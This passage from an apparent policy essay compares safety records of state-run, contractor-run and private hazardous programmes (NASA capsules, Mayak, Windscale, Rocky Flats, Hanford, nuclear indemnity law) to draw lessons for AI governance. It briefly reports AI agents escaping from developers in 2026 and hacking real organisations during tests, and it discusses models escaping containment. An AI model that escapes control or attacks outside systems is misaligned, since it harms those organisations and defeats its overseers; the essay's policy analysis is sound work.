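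NASA required its new capsules, Crew Dragon and Starliner, to have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a space station mission. Proving this from flights alone would take about 800 in a row without a loss, so NASA had to rely on engineering analysis and ground tests. The two capsules had the same customer, safety requirement and type of contract. As with Fukushima and Onagawa, the form of ownership can't explain why Crew Dragon has flown safely 21 times while Starliner is not approved to carry a crew.

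Poor supervision may partly explain Starliner's problems. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), investigators found that NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had limited the agency's knowledge of Starliner's development, and that Boeing hadn't supervised its subcontractors closely enough. However, NASA supervised SpaceX in a similar way, so differences between the companies must also matter.

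SpaceX is known for testing hardware until it fails. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon exploded on a test stand as engineers prepared to fire its escape engines. Nobody was hurt, and SpaceX replaced the valves that had caused the explosion before any crew flew. Several prototypes of its much larger Starship rocket have also exploded on flights without a crew. *What's Happening in Space Policy September 27-October 3, 2026* (2026) listed Starship's fourteenth test flight as its first attempt to reach orbit.

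Counting these explosions as accidents would make SpaceX look far more dangerous than the Shuttle programme, which carried astronauts on its first launch. An uncrewed failure can be a sign of caution, because it exposes a fault before anyone's life depends on the vehicle, but only if the developer then fixes the cause. NASA reported that Starliner's first uncrewed flight revealed two software errors and a loss of communications, yet the thruster problems continued through a second test and into the crewed flight. The Soviet Union had even clearer warnings before Soyuz 1.

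Failed tests can also harm outsiders. In January 2025 a Starship broke up and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course. AI developers can likewise learn a lot by provoking a model to misbehave, provided it can't escape. But the agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 hacked real organisations during tests.

### Artemis and the new race to the Moon

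NASA's Artemis programme is a hybrid of state and private development, with a strong element of a state-led race. President Trump has ordered a return to the Moon by 2028, and China plans to land its own astronauts by 2030. NASA owns much of the Artemis rocket's design and supervises subcontractors more directly than it did for Starliner, but it is buying the Moon landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin.

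On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the capsule's heat shield lost charred material in more than 100 places. NASA investigated for two years and decided to fly Artemis II with the same kind of shield but change the re-entry path, which it expected to reduce the damage. Replacing the shield would have caused a long delay. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, argued publicly that NASA didn't understand the problem well enough.

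Artemis II carried four people around the Moon and back safely in April 2026. This is weak evidence that the decision was right, since a single safe flight is compatible with almost any level of risk. But NASA also showed it was willing to wait when it postponed the launch from February to fix leaks and other faults. It then made the programme more gradual by changing Artemis III from a landing to a test in Earth orbit and moving the first landing to Artemis IV.

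In October 2026, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was still worried about Artemis IV and was preparing to recommend that Isaacman re-examine the plans for it, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Congress created the panel after the Apollo 1 fire but gave it no power to stop a launch. NASA makes that decision, and it also has to meet the president's deadline.

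## State-run weapons plants: Mayak and Windscale

NASA had to explain its accidents to Congress and the public, but the managers of Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Ural Mountains, had to satisfy only the political leaders who wanted the plutonium. No outside regulator, court or customer could object to how they worked, and the plant's existence was a state secret. Mayak is therefore one of the closest known cases to a purely state-led race. Britain's plutonium plant at Windscale, in north-west England, was also state-owned, but it operated under an elected government. Both plants had serious accidents in the autumn of 1957, eleven days apart.

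To make plutonium for a bomb, engineers load uranium into a reactor, where neutrons turn a little of it into plutonium. They take the uranium out, leave it in water for several weeks while the most intense radioactivity fades, and dissolve it in acid to separate the plutonium. This leaves a large volume of dangerously radioactive liquid, which the plant has to store.

The *sievert* (Sv) measures how much harm a dose of radiation is likely to do. People receive a few thousandths of a sievert a year from natural sources, and the usual limit for nuclear workers today is 0.02 Sv a year. A dose of several sieverts in a short time can kill.

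### Saving the uranium

The Soviet Union started building Mayak in 1946, mostly with prisoners and soldiers, and switched on the plant's first reactor in June 1948. The operators had to shut it down on 20 January 1949. Zhores Medvedev explains in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that the aluminium tubes holding the uranium had corroded and leaked water into the surrounding graphite, which had to stay dry for the reactor to work.

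The operators could safely empty the reactor by dropping the uranium blocks into a pool of water underneath, as they normally did, and sending them for processing. But this could damage the blocks, and the country didn't have enough fresh uranium for a second load. Nobody knew whether the first load contained enough plutonium for a bomb. The alternative was to pull the blocks out through the top of the reactor, sort them by hand and reuse the good ones.

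Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the bomb programme, chose the second option together with its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, and two senior officials. A Russian history that Medvedev quotes describes the choice as "whether to save the people, or to save the uranium load". The plant's male staff and thousands of prisoners removed about 39,000 blocks over 39 days.

The plant's chief engineer later said that Kurchatov, unlike most of the staff, understood the danger. Kurchatov still went into the reactor hall to inspect blocks himself. Indifference to prisoners' lives made the decision easier, but he also risked his own life, so the deadline was probably the main reason for the decision. Medvedev believes the operation had more victims than the Chernobyl clean-up, but nobody has published a count.

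Conditions at the plant stayed bad after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to Medvedev, workers at the separation plant received an average of 1.13 Sv in 1951, more than 50 times today's usual annual limit. Doctors diagnosed 2,089 workers with radiation sickness while the plant was establishing plutonium production.

The managers must have known about much of this harm. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, the plant measured the exposure of more than 95% of its professional radiation workers and gave them medical examinations, under a programme that began when the plant opened. But Medvedev reports that the plant did almost no measuring in its first months. The accounts may differ partly because they cover different people, since the prisoners had no dosimeters. In 1951, 13 prisoners received high doses, one of them fatal, while digging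 a trench in contaminated soil beside the separation plant.

The managers could have slowed production, rotated staff more often and cleaned up the site. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that average external doses later fell from about 0.2 Sv a year or more until 1953 to no more than 0.005 Sv a year in the last 20 years it covers.

Radiation had a real long-term effect on the workers, but its size is hard to measure precisely. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues, 2015) covers 25,757 workers, of whom 1,825 had died of solid cancers outside the lungs, liver and bones. It estimates that each sievert of external radiation raised the risk of such a death by about 12% (95% confidence interval 3% to 21%). *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* gives an average dose of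 about 0.43 Sv for a similar group, at which the increase would be about 5%. Lung cancer killed another 895 workers. Inhaled plutonium caused some of those deaths, but many of the men also smoked.

### Waste in the Techa river

From 1949 to 1956 the plant released liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages downstream with drinking water. The waste contained about 100 petabecquerels of radioactivity, or 100 million billion radioactive decays a second. About 95% of it entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*.

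Most of the dumping at Mayak happened after the first Soviet bomb test, so the rush to build a first bomb can't explain it. The Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly but still had far fewer weapons than the United States, and its leaders wanted more plutonium. An AI race might continue in the same way if the first government to build AGI found that its rival was only months behind.

In the summer of 1951, officials surveyed the river. Cochran, Norris and Suokko (1993), in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*, report that the radiation at some spots on the riverbank in Metlino, a village of 1,200 people 7 km downstream, would have given someone a year's normal dose in a few minutes. They estimate that the villagers eventually received an average of 1.4 Sv. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside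 Residents*, put the dose at up to 1.7 Sv for the worst-affected of the villages that the authorities later evacuated.

In September 1951 Mayak began diverting its most radioactive waste to Lake Karachay, which had no surface outlet. This less harmful option had existed from the start, but it was still a poor one. The lake partly dried out in 1967, and the wind spread radioactive dust over an area with about 41,500 inhabitants.

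The plant's managers knew they were putting radioactive waste into a river, though they may not have expected so much of it to collect near the villages. After the 1951 survey, they could no longer claim not to know. Officials restricted the use of the upper river, but Cochran and colleagues found that nobody had warned any of the 124,000 people along the river system about the radiation. A warning would have revealed what the plant was doing. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961, but Standring and colleagues point out that the villagers had received most of their dose by then.

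Researchers found 37 cases of leukaemia among about 28,000 exposed villagers, compared with an expected 14 to 23. Allowing for chance, the plausible range is 26 to 51, so some excess is likely even against the higher expectation. The early evidence for other cancers was weak. More recent preliminary results, summarised by the US Department of Energy (2020), indicate an excess of both leukaemia and solid cancers. But researchers had to estimate each villager's dose decades later from where the villager lived and what they probably drank.

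### The 1957 explosion

By 1953 Mayak was storing its most radioactive liquid in steel tanks underground, with water flowing around them to keep them cool. Cochran and colleagues trace how this system failed:

1. Some of the instruments that monitored the tanks broke, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them.
2. As liquid evaporated, the tanks became lighter and rose in the surrounding water. This broke the seals on their pipes, and waste leaked into the cooling water.
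3. The plant couldn't treat that much contaminated water, so the operators began cooling the tanks only part of the time.
4. The cooling of one unmonitored tank failed. The waste dried out and heated up to about 350°C, leaving an explosive mixture of nitrates and acetates.

The tank exploded on 29 September 1957 with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. The explosion, known as the Kyshtym accident after a nearby town, released about 740 PBq of radioactivity. About 90% of this fell close to the tank, and the rest drifted up to 300 km over an area where 270,000 people lived.

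Unlike the decision in 1949, the failure to prevent the explosion looks more like neglect than a deliberate sacrifice of safety. The operators knew that the instruments had failed and that the cooling was intermittent, but they may not have understood that the dried waste could explode. They could have installed spare instruments and more water-treatment capacity, or stopped producing waste until the cooling worked reliably. Each would have cost money or reduced plutonium output. An AI developer could end up in the same position if it kept training a model after its monitoring tools had stopped working properly.

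The authorities evacuated about 1,100 people from the three nearest villages, but only after seven to ten days. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* estimates external doses of 0.65 to 1.3 Sv for these villages. Another 6,500 people stayed for about eight months and ate contaminated food without restriction for the first three to six. A follow-up of the three nearest villages found no extra cancers, but it could easily have missed them because it had about 1,000 residents and no good comparison group. Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) credit the protective measures as a whole with considerably reducing people's doses.

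Secrecy continued long after the emergency. Officials ordered farmers to kill their livestock and bury their crops without saying why, and the regional press speculated that a strange glow in the sky was polar lights, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, described the accident in 1976. Six years later Soran and Stillman, in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, accepted that the area was contaminated but rejected his explanation that a waste accident had caused it. They were wrong, even though they worked at Los Alamos, one of the best-informed nuclear laboratories in the world. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

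### The Windscale fire

Britain was also in a hurry. Its leaders wanted a hydrogen bomb to deter an enemy, and they hoped that developing one would help restore the wartime nuclear partnership that the United States had ended in 1946. To get more bomb material from the two Windscale reactors, engineers cut back the metal fins that cooled the fuel and loaded new kinds of cartridges, which left less margin for error.

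Despite the hurry, Windscale's reactors were given filters on their chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research laboratory, insisted on them after hearing that an American reactor had emitted radioactive particles. Part of the chimneys had already been built, so the filters had to go on top, at great expense, and people called them "Cockcroft's Folly". The American particles later turned out to have come from a chemical plant. Britain got one of its most useful safeguards partly because of this mistake, but also because a senior scientist could argue openly with the project's engineers and win.

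Neutrons cause graphite to store energy, which it can suddenly release as heat. Windscale's operators therefore warmed the graphite periodically to release the energy gradually. They did this in October 1957 and heated the reactor a second time when some of the graphite seemed to be cooling too soon. Because of where they were placed, the temperature sensors did not measure the hottest parts of the core during this procedure. On 10 October the operators discovered that the fuel was on fire. They put it out with water the next day.

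The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, but a lot of radioactive iodine escaped and settled on pasture. Within days the authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. By one estimate, the fire would eventually cause about 100 cancer deaths, though studies of the population suggest fewer.

Sir William Penney, who led the design of Britain's nuclear weapons, chaired the inquiry. His committee spent nine days at the plant and interviewed 37 people for its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. On 29 October, an opposition MP asked in Parliament for a further inquiry under a scientist less closely involved in the work (Hansard, 1957). Ten days later, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan admitted that such a scientist would be hard to find because all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale (Hansard, 1957).

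Macmillan gave Parliament what he called a "less technical version" of Penney's report. He said there was no evidence of significant harm and that the Authority would accept responsibility for compensation. He withheld the full report until the government's normal 30-year secrecy limit expired. According to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), he had ordered a rewrite after officials warned that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry.

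He also feared the fire would help Americans who opposed a new partnership, as the official historian Lorna Arnold told Barnaby (1998) in *No stranger to fall-out*. The published version criticised some of the staff, which Arnold considered unfair. She called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" because of the plant's many deficiencies. But after studying the secret papers, she concluded that the fire's precise cause was still unclear, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

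| | Mayak explosion | Windscale fire |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Soviet state | British state |
| Independent safety regulator | None | None |
| Known weakness in monitoring | Broken instruments on the waste tanks | Badly placed temperature sensors |
| First protection for the public | Evacuation of three villages after 7–10 days | Milk ban within days |
| First official account of the cause | After almost 32 years | After four weeks |

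Both states relied on the people who ran the plants to judge whether they were safe. British democracy forced the government to acknowledge and respond to the Windscale fire, and Parliament created a licensing system and an inspectorate for nuclear reactors. But it exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, so the Authority still had no independent regulator.

### Dictatorship, old science or the technology?

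Stalin's dictatorship explains much of Mayak's record. A democracy would have found it very hard to use prisoners to empty a damaged reactor. Medvedev also describes how the Soviet authorities sent many former prisoners from secret nuclear sites to remote mines after their sentences, to stop them revealing what they had seen. But Windscale had the same combination of military urgency, weak monitoring and official concealment, though it did much less harm. If a democratic government ran an AI race, Windscale would be the better guide to what might go wrong. But an accident in a classified data centre might leave no visible trace, whereas the Windscale fire was hard to hide because the British government had to stop people drinking contaminated milk.

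Limited scientific knowledge is another explanation. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the high exposures at Mayak to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Nobody had run reactors like these for long, and the tube corrosion in 1948 was a surprise. Ignorance explains later events less convincingly. Kurchatov understood the danger when he chose to save the uranium, and officials had the results of the river survey years before most of the evacuations. The Windscale operators also knew that graphite could release energy suddenly, though not enough about how it would behave. Developers of advanced AI may understand its hazards no better than these engineers understood theirs, so a failure caused by ignorance is still a relevant warning.

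Plutonium production might also be so dirty that any owner would have caused similar harm. The American plant at Hanford, which a contractor ran for the government, used much the same process and also released radioactivity into a river, though a far larger one. Its workers received substantially lower doses than Mayak's, so such high doses were avoidable with this technology. But a state owned Hanford too, and no company has made plutonium for bombs at its own expense to sell in a competitive market, so nobody can say whether a company would have been more careful.

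Mayak's history is some of the best evidence against blaming state ownership alone. The state owned the plant throughout, yet average radiation doses fell to a small fraction of their early level. Knowledge and equipment improved, and the government needed plutonium less urgently. It's hard to separate these causes, but a state can clearly run a plant much more carefully after years of running it recklessly.

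Mayak and Windscale are also famous because things went wrong there. The Soviet Union built two more plutonium centres in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk and Tomsk, that far fewer people have studied. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes three decades of joint American and Russian research on Mayak, whereas the site near Tomsk, now called Seversk, appeared on the programme of a 2024 workshop only as a possible pilot study. If the other plants were much safer, Mayak makes state programmes look worse than they usually were, but a plant can also seem safe because its government hid its accidents.

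## Contractor-run weapons plants: Rocky Flats, Hanford and indemnification

A third plutonium accident happened in the United States in the autumn of 1957. On 11 September, 18 days before the Mayak explosion, plutonium caught fire at Rocky Flats, about 25 km from Denver, Colorado. The plant made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. The government owned it but a company, Dow Chemical, ran it, so Rocky Flats is a precedent for a hybrid programme.

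### Who owns, who runs and who pays

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant, the government decides what to make and how much, pays for the buildings and equipment, and hires a company to run the plant. GAO (1989), the audit agency of Congress, traced the arrangement to the 1940s, when the government needed industrial expertise to build weapons quickly. According to the Energy Department, even the largest companies accepted such hazardous work only because of the war and because the government protected them from financial liability.

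| | Mayak | Rocky Flats | Privately owned US power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | State | State | Company |
| Daily operator | State | Company | Company |
| Who decides how much to produce | State | State | Company |
| Who pays for safety equipment | State | State | Company, often through its customers |
| Who pays for harm to neighbours | State, if it chooses | State, under a promise to the contractor | Insurers and all reactor owners, up to a limit |
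| Nuclear safety regulator | None | The owner | Independent commission |

*Indemnification* is the state's promise to pay damages that a contractor would otherwise owe. In the 1980s the Energy Department also paid its contractors' fines, unless their top managers had acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct.

Under many of these contracts, known as *cost-plus-award-fee* contracts, the government repaid the company's costs and added a fixed base fee, plus an award based on how well officials thought it had performed. Suppose a plant's contractor can earn an award of up to $10 million, mostly for meeting production targets. The government would repay the $50 million cost of a new ventilation system, but closing the plant for two months to install it could cost the contractor more than $1 million of the award. If the plant keeps running and an accident does $500 million of damage to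 the neighbours, the government pays, and the contractor risks only its fees and the contract.

The contractor therefore has no financial reason to cut safety spending, but it does have a reason to avoid delay. The government bears the cost of accidents, so it could correct this by basing the award mainly on safety. At Rocky Flats, it based the award mainly on production for many years.

### Fires and leaking drums under Dow

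Plutonium metal can catch fire by itself in air, so workers at Rocky Flats handled it through gloves fixed to sealed boxes. The 1957 fire started in one of these boxes and burned the filters that kept plutonium out of the plant's exhaust air, and plutonium escaped through the chimney. Neither Dow nor the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plant, told the neighbours.

Hundreds of fires broke out over the years, according to *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*, but workers put most of them out easily. The worst began on 11 May 1969, when oily rags containing plutonium ignited in a building that held about 3.5 tonnes of the metal. Firefighters stopped it before it burned through the roof. General Edward Giller, a senior official at the commission, told Congress the next year that the fire had come close to contaminating hundreds of square miles. Much of the plastic around the sealed boxes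 was flammable, even though the 1957 fire had already shown the danger.

After the 1969 fire, a group of Colorado scientists tested the soil outside the plant and found plutonium. *Transuranium Elements Around the Rocky Flats Plant* reports that the commission's own laboratory found it too. Much of it had come from drums of contaminated oil that Dow had stored outdoors, where they leaked for years. In 1976 one of the commission's scientists published a map of the contamination. According to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a campaign group, the map showed that plutonium from the plant had reached the whole city of Denver, in amounts that fell with distance. Later research for the state of Colorado estimated that the cancer risk to the public was small.

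Dow's staff knew the drums were leaking, but the public learned of the contamination only because independent scientists looked for it. The commission, which regulated its own plants, had little reason to publicise the problem.

### Rockwell's bonuses and the FBI raid

Rockwell International took over Rocky Flats in 1975. Between 1986 and 1988, the Energy Department appraised the plant's safety three times and made 230 recommendations. Many of these dealt with managers' inattention to safety and poor protection against radiation and fire, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988).

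Rockwell received $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal years 1986 to 1988, about 84% of the amount available, according to GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats* (1989). GAO found that the Department of Energy had played down safety and environmental problems and put more emphasis on production. The department's headquarters hadn't reviewed the local office's evaluations.

On 6 June 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993) describes what a grand jury heard from 110 witnesses over the next two years. One worker said he had warned his foreman that blocks of hazardous waste were leaking, and that the foreman had told him to cap the soft blocks with concrete to fool inspectors. An Energy Department inspector said the plant's manager had built a fence to keep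 him away from the blocks after he reported leaks.

The jurors wanted to indict five managers from Rockwell and three from the Energy Department, but prosecutors had been negotiating a settlement that charged no individuals. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours and paid a fine of $18.5 million. *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe* reports that a House subcommittee later argued that the deal had saved Rockwell millions of dollars in further fines, and that the Justice Department called the subcommittee's report misleading and defended its prosecutors' judgement.

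The prosecutors wrote in a memorandum to the court that the department's local office had "identified with rather than regulated Rockwell." Although they thought it was wrong to burn hazardous waste in one of the plant's incinerators, they said they weren't charging Rockwell for it because the department had endorsed and directed the practice.

Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) also reported that Rockwell controlled the department through the flow of information about conditions at the plant. Prosecutors told the jurors that some of the jurors' statements had no evidence behind them. Still, a contractor that runs a plant every day knows more about it than the officials who decide its bonus.

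In June 1989 the energy secretary announced that safety, health and environmental performance would determine at least 51% of each award. GAO's *Increased Rating Results in Award Fee to Rocky Flats Contractor* (1992) examined an evaluation of EG&G, which had replaced Rockwell. An increase in EG&G's score from 76 to 86 raised its award from zero to $1.73 million. Giving safety more weight has little effect if officials are willing to raise low scores.

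### Who finally paid

In 1990, landowners near Rocky Flats sued Dow and Rockwell for contaminating their land. According to Claims Journal (2008), a judge awarded them up to $725 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. An appeals court overturned that judgment, and the two sides settled for $375 million in 2016.

CBS News reported that Rockwell's share of the settlement was $244 million and Dow's was $131 million, and that both companies expected the Energy Department to repay them in full. In December 2016 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which decides disputes over federal contracts, ordered the government to cover it. Dow reported receiving its full share the following month.

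| Payment | Amount | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell's award fees, 1986–1988 | $26.8 million | Government |
| Rockwell's criminal fine, 1992 | $18.5 million | Rockwell |
| Clean-up of the site, finished in 2005 | About $7 billion | Government |
| Settlement with landowners, 2016 | $375 million | Government, through the indemnity |

Rockwell's fine was therefore smaller than the bonuses it received for three years. The company also lost the contract in 1989, which may have hurt it more. Dow had left 41 years before the settlement, and none of the people who had decided where to put the drums would have paid for the damage.

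### Hanford

Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium from 1944 until the 1980s. In December 1949, when General Electric ran the site, the air force wanted to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium production from a distance. Operators dissolved uranium fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, instead of the usual three months or so, and did not filter the gases. The experiment, called the Green Run, released roughly 8,000 curies (0.3 PBq) of radioactive iodine, hundreds of times as much as the Three Mile Island accident did. The public learned of it only in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old documents.

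The government wanted the Green Run release for military reasons, and its contractor carried it out. The release was a small part of Hanford's pollution, since much more iodine had escaped during ordinary production in the 1940s. But it's unusually clear evidence that a government may choose to expose its own citizens to a hazard to learn more about an enemy, and that hiring a company to run the plant doesn't necessarily prevent this.

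Hanford also stored waste in 177 underground tanks, about a third of which have probably leaked. In 1973 one tank lost about 115,000 gallons over several weeks. By then another contractor, Atlantic Richfield Hanford, ran the tanks. Its staff had recorded the falling level, but nobody had reviewed the readings in time. This resembles the neglect of the waste tanks at Mayak, except that Hanford's instruments worked.

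### Two systems for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created different compensation systems for power reactors and government contractors. Owners of power reactors buy private insurance for the first $500 million of damage to the public. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The total available is more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the industry owes nothing beyond this limit and that Congress would have to approve any further payment.

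The Energy Department must itself indemnify its nuclear contractors, according to its *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023). In 2005 Congress set the indemnity at $10 billion for an accident in the United States, and the amount rises with inflation. The contractor's liability is capped at the same amount, so the indemnity covers all of it and the contractor normally doesn't need to buy insurance. The department can offer these indemnities until the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society.

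Lawyers for the contractors argue that indemnification protects victims as well as companies. Brown (2021) points out that a large accident could bankrupt a contractor and leave injured people without compensation, which is the judgment-proof problem from the victims' side. That is a good argument for a public fund, but it doesn't justify exempting the contractor from paying into it.

*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) modelled how much such contributions affect when a power company installs safety equipment that regulators have required without a deadline. At the time, each owner had to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after an accident anywhere in the industry. In the model, the company waited 3.81 years. Raising the contribution to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.58 years. But if installing the equipment also cut the company's contribution by 30%,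 it waited 1.65 years.

These results depend on invented accident probabilities and costs, and on the assumption that the company can't pass its contribution on to customers. Still, they suggest that making an operator pay more improves safety less than tying its payment to how safe it is. The same should apply to an AI contractor. A government could, for example, offer it a cheaper or wider indemnity if it passed an independent test of its containment.

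Reactor owners also have more reason to prevent some kinds of harm than others. In *Fission Stories*, a series for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum described a company that spent about $100 million on an extra emergency generator, which regulators hadn't required, to reduce the number of days its two reactors had to be shut down. Yet owners weren't willing to spend about $15 million per reactor on filters that would catch radioactivity after a meltdown. A reactor that had melted down would be worthless to its owner, and Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, notes that a filter wouldn't lower the insurance premium either. At Windscale, by contrast, a state project had paid for filters that mainly protected the neighbours.

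GAO's comparison of two government departments is a reason not to expect too much from fines. The Defense Department made its contractors pay their own penalties for breaking hazardous-waste law, while the Energy Department covered its contractors' penalties. Yet between 1983 and 1989, inspectors found serious violations at nearly the same rate, in 33% of inspections at the Defense Department's contractor-run sites and 35% at the Energy Department's.

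The two groups did different work, so their risks may also have differed. Regulators also rarely imposed fines. They found serious violations in 160 inspections of the Defense Department's sites but assessed only nine penalties against its contractors, who settled six for a total of $888,000. The comparison therefore shows that small and unlikely fines made little visible difference, but it doesn't show that larger ones would fail.

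### The 1988 reforms and the Safety Board

In 1988, a year before the raid on Rocky Flats, Congress made the Energy Department's indemnity compulsory but allowed the department to fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules. The fines were at first limited to $100,000 a day for each violation. Congress exempted the non-profit operators of several laboratories, including Los Alamos. In 2005 it ended this exemption for new contracts, but limited a non-profit contractor's fines in any year to the fees it earned.

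Congress also created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of five experts. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, quotes the law's description of the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants. The board can investigate a plant, but the Energy Department can reject its advice, as the Weapons Complex Monitor notes.

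This arrangement depends on the board having members and the department giving it information. The board lost its quorum early in 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations and could offer only nonbinding advice. By July 2026 Patricia Lee was its only member, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

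That month Lee (2026) told Congress that the board faced the worst access problems in its history. In the first half of 2026, the Energy Department had refused eight requests and left many others unanswered. It had stopped the board's staff from joining a regular call about safety at the department's sites and from receiving weekly reports on the Y-12 plant. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, the board couldn't review electrical testers that the plant relies on to keep stray electricity away from nuclear explosives.

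The department said that some of the documents concerned decisions it hadn't yet made and others covered facilities the board doesn't oversee. Some of this may be true, since its sites do contain such facilities. But Lee wrote that the department had blacked out information her staff needed to judge safety at facilities the board does oversee. She was also concerned that the refusals came as the plants were considerably increasing production.

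In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the government's nuclear site in Nevada. The department had meanwhile revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four others under an initiative called Project Velocity, which it described as a move from following procedures to accountability for results. In a letter, two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the changes had weakened safety and how much contractors had influenced them (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

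In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access, and Congress responded by clarifying the board's rights in law, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. A similar board for AI would be more robust if it could order work to stop until it received the information it needed. Without that power, it would have to wait for Congress to act, which might take too long in a fast race.

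### Indemnity for AI contractors

An American AI company can't get an open-ended indemnity from most government customers. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to promise money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so if a company's standard terms required a federal agency to cover the company's losses, that clause would be unenforceable.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, is the main exception for defence work. It lets senior officials indemnify a contractor against unusually hazardous risks, with no fixed limit. The protection doesn't cover losses caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's top managers. The Pentagon has used the law to protect companies that make rocket propellant and anthrax vaccine.

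The contract has to define the hazardous risk that the indemnity covers. A company that wanted protection in case its model escaped would have to describe this danger to the government, and a senior official would have to accept that it was serious enough to cover. This could make the company and the government discuss a hazard that both would rather ignore. But once the company had the indemnity, it would have less financial reason to prevent an escape, unless the government made safety a condition of the contract.

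The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers narrower protection. The Department of Homeland Security can approve an anti-terrorism technology and limit its seller's liability to a set amount of insurance if the technology fails to prevent or reduce the harm from a terrorist attack. This could cover an AI system that screens for weapons at stadium entrances. The protection applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model caused a disaster without one.

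In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It has published few of the terms, and there is no public sign that it promised to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Unless the *Boyle* defence protects them, the companies probably remain liable for their own mistakes, and most of their business is with other customers who can sue them.

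A large classified programme would probably lead companies to ask for more indemnification. Insurers would have little information to set a premium, and a company's lawyers would want to know who would pay if a model built on the government's orders caused a disaster. An indemnity costs the government nothing until something goes wrong, so officials in a hurry might see it as an easy way to get reluctant companies to take part, as their predecessors did in the 1940s.

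The system for power reactors would be harder to copy because it spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors, and there are only a few frontier AI companies. Five companies would each have to contribute about $3.2 billion to match the $16 billion available for a nuclear accident, and even $16 billion would be a tiny part of the cost of a global AI disaster. But each company would have a reason to find out how careful the others were, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

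### Weaknesses and checks in a hybrid programme

A government programme run by a contractor can combine the worst incentives of a state and a company. At Rocky Flats, the government wanted weapons and the contractor wanted its award for making them. The contractor did not fear lawsuits because the government had indemnified it. It also controlled information, which made it harder for officials to see the problems. When prosecutors arrived, the contractor could also say that the government had told it to do some of the things it did.

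But having a company involved also made it possible to hold someone responsible. Most courts at the time held that states couldn't fine a federal agency for violating hazardous-waste law, but regulators could use all their powers against a contractor. Prosecutors could charge Rockwell with crimes, and the landowners could sue private companies. The same claims against the government might have failed under sovereign immunity. The indemnity ensured there was money to pay the landowners, although they had to wait 26 years.

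The government could also replace Rockwell with another company, which is harder to do with a state organisation that employs all the country's experts. A national AI project with only one capable contractor would lack this advantage.

A contractor can also bring its own caution. The chemical company DuPont built Hanford and ran it until 1946. The government paid its costs plus a $1 fee and covered its risks. The physicists who designed the first large reactor calculated that it needed about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers insisted on adding about 500 more in case the calculation was wrong. Soon after the reactor started, a product of the nuclear reaction that nobody had allowed for began to shut it down, and the extra fuel kept it running. The spare channels protected output more than safety, but they show that a company with almost no money at stake may still leave room for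 mistakes. The engineers could add them because the army accepted the extra cost and delay, even during the war.

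## Military safety engineering and independent testing

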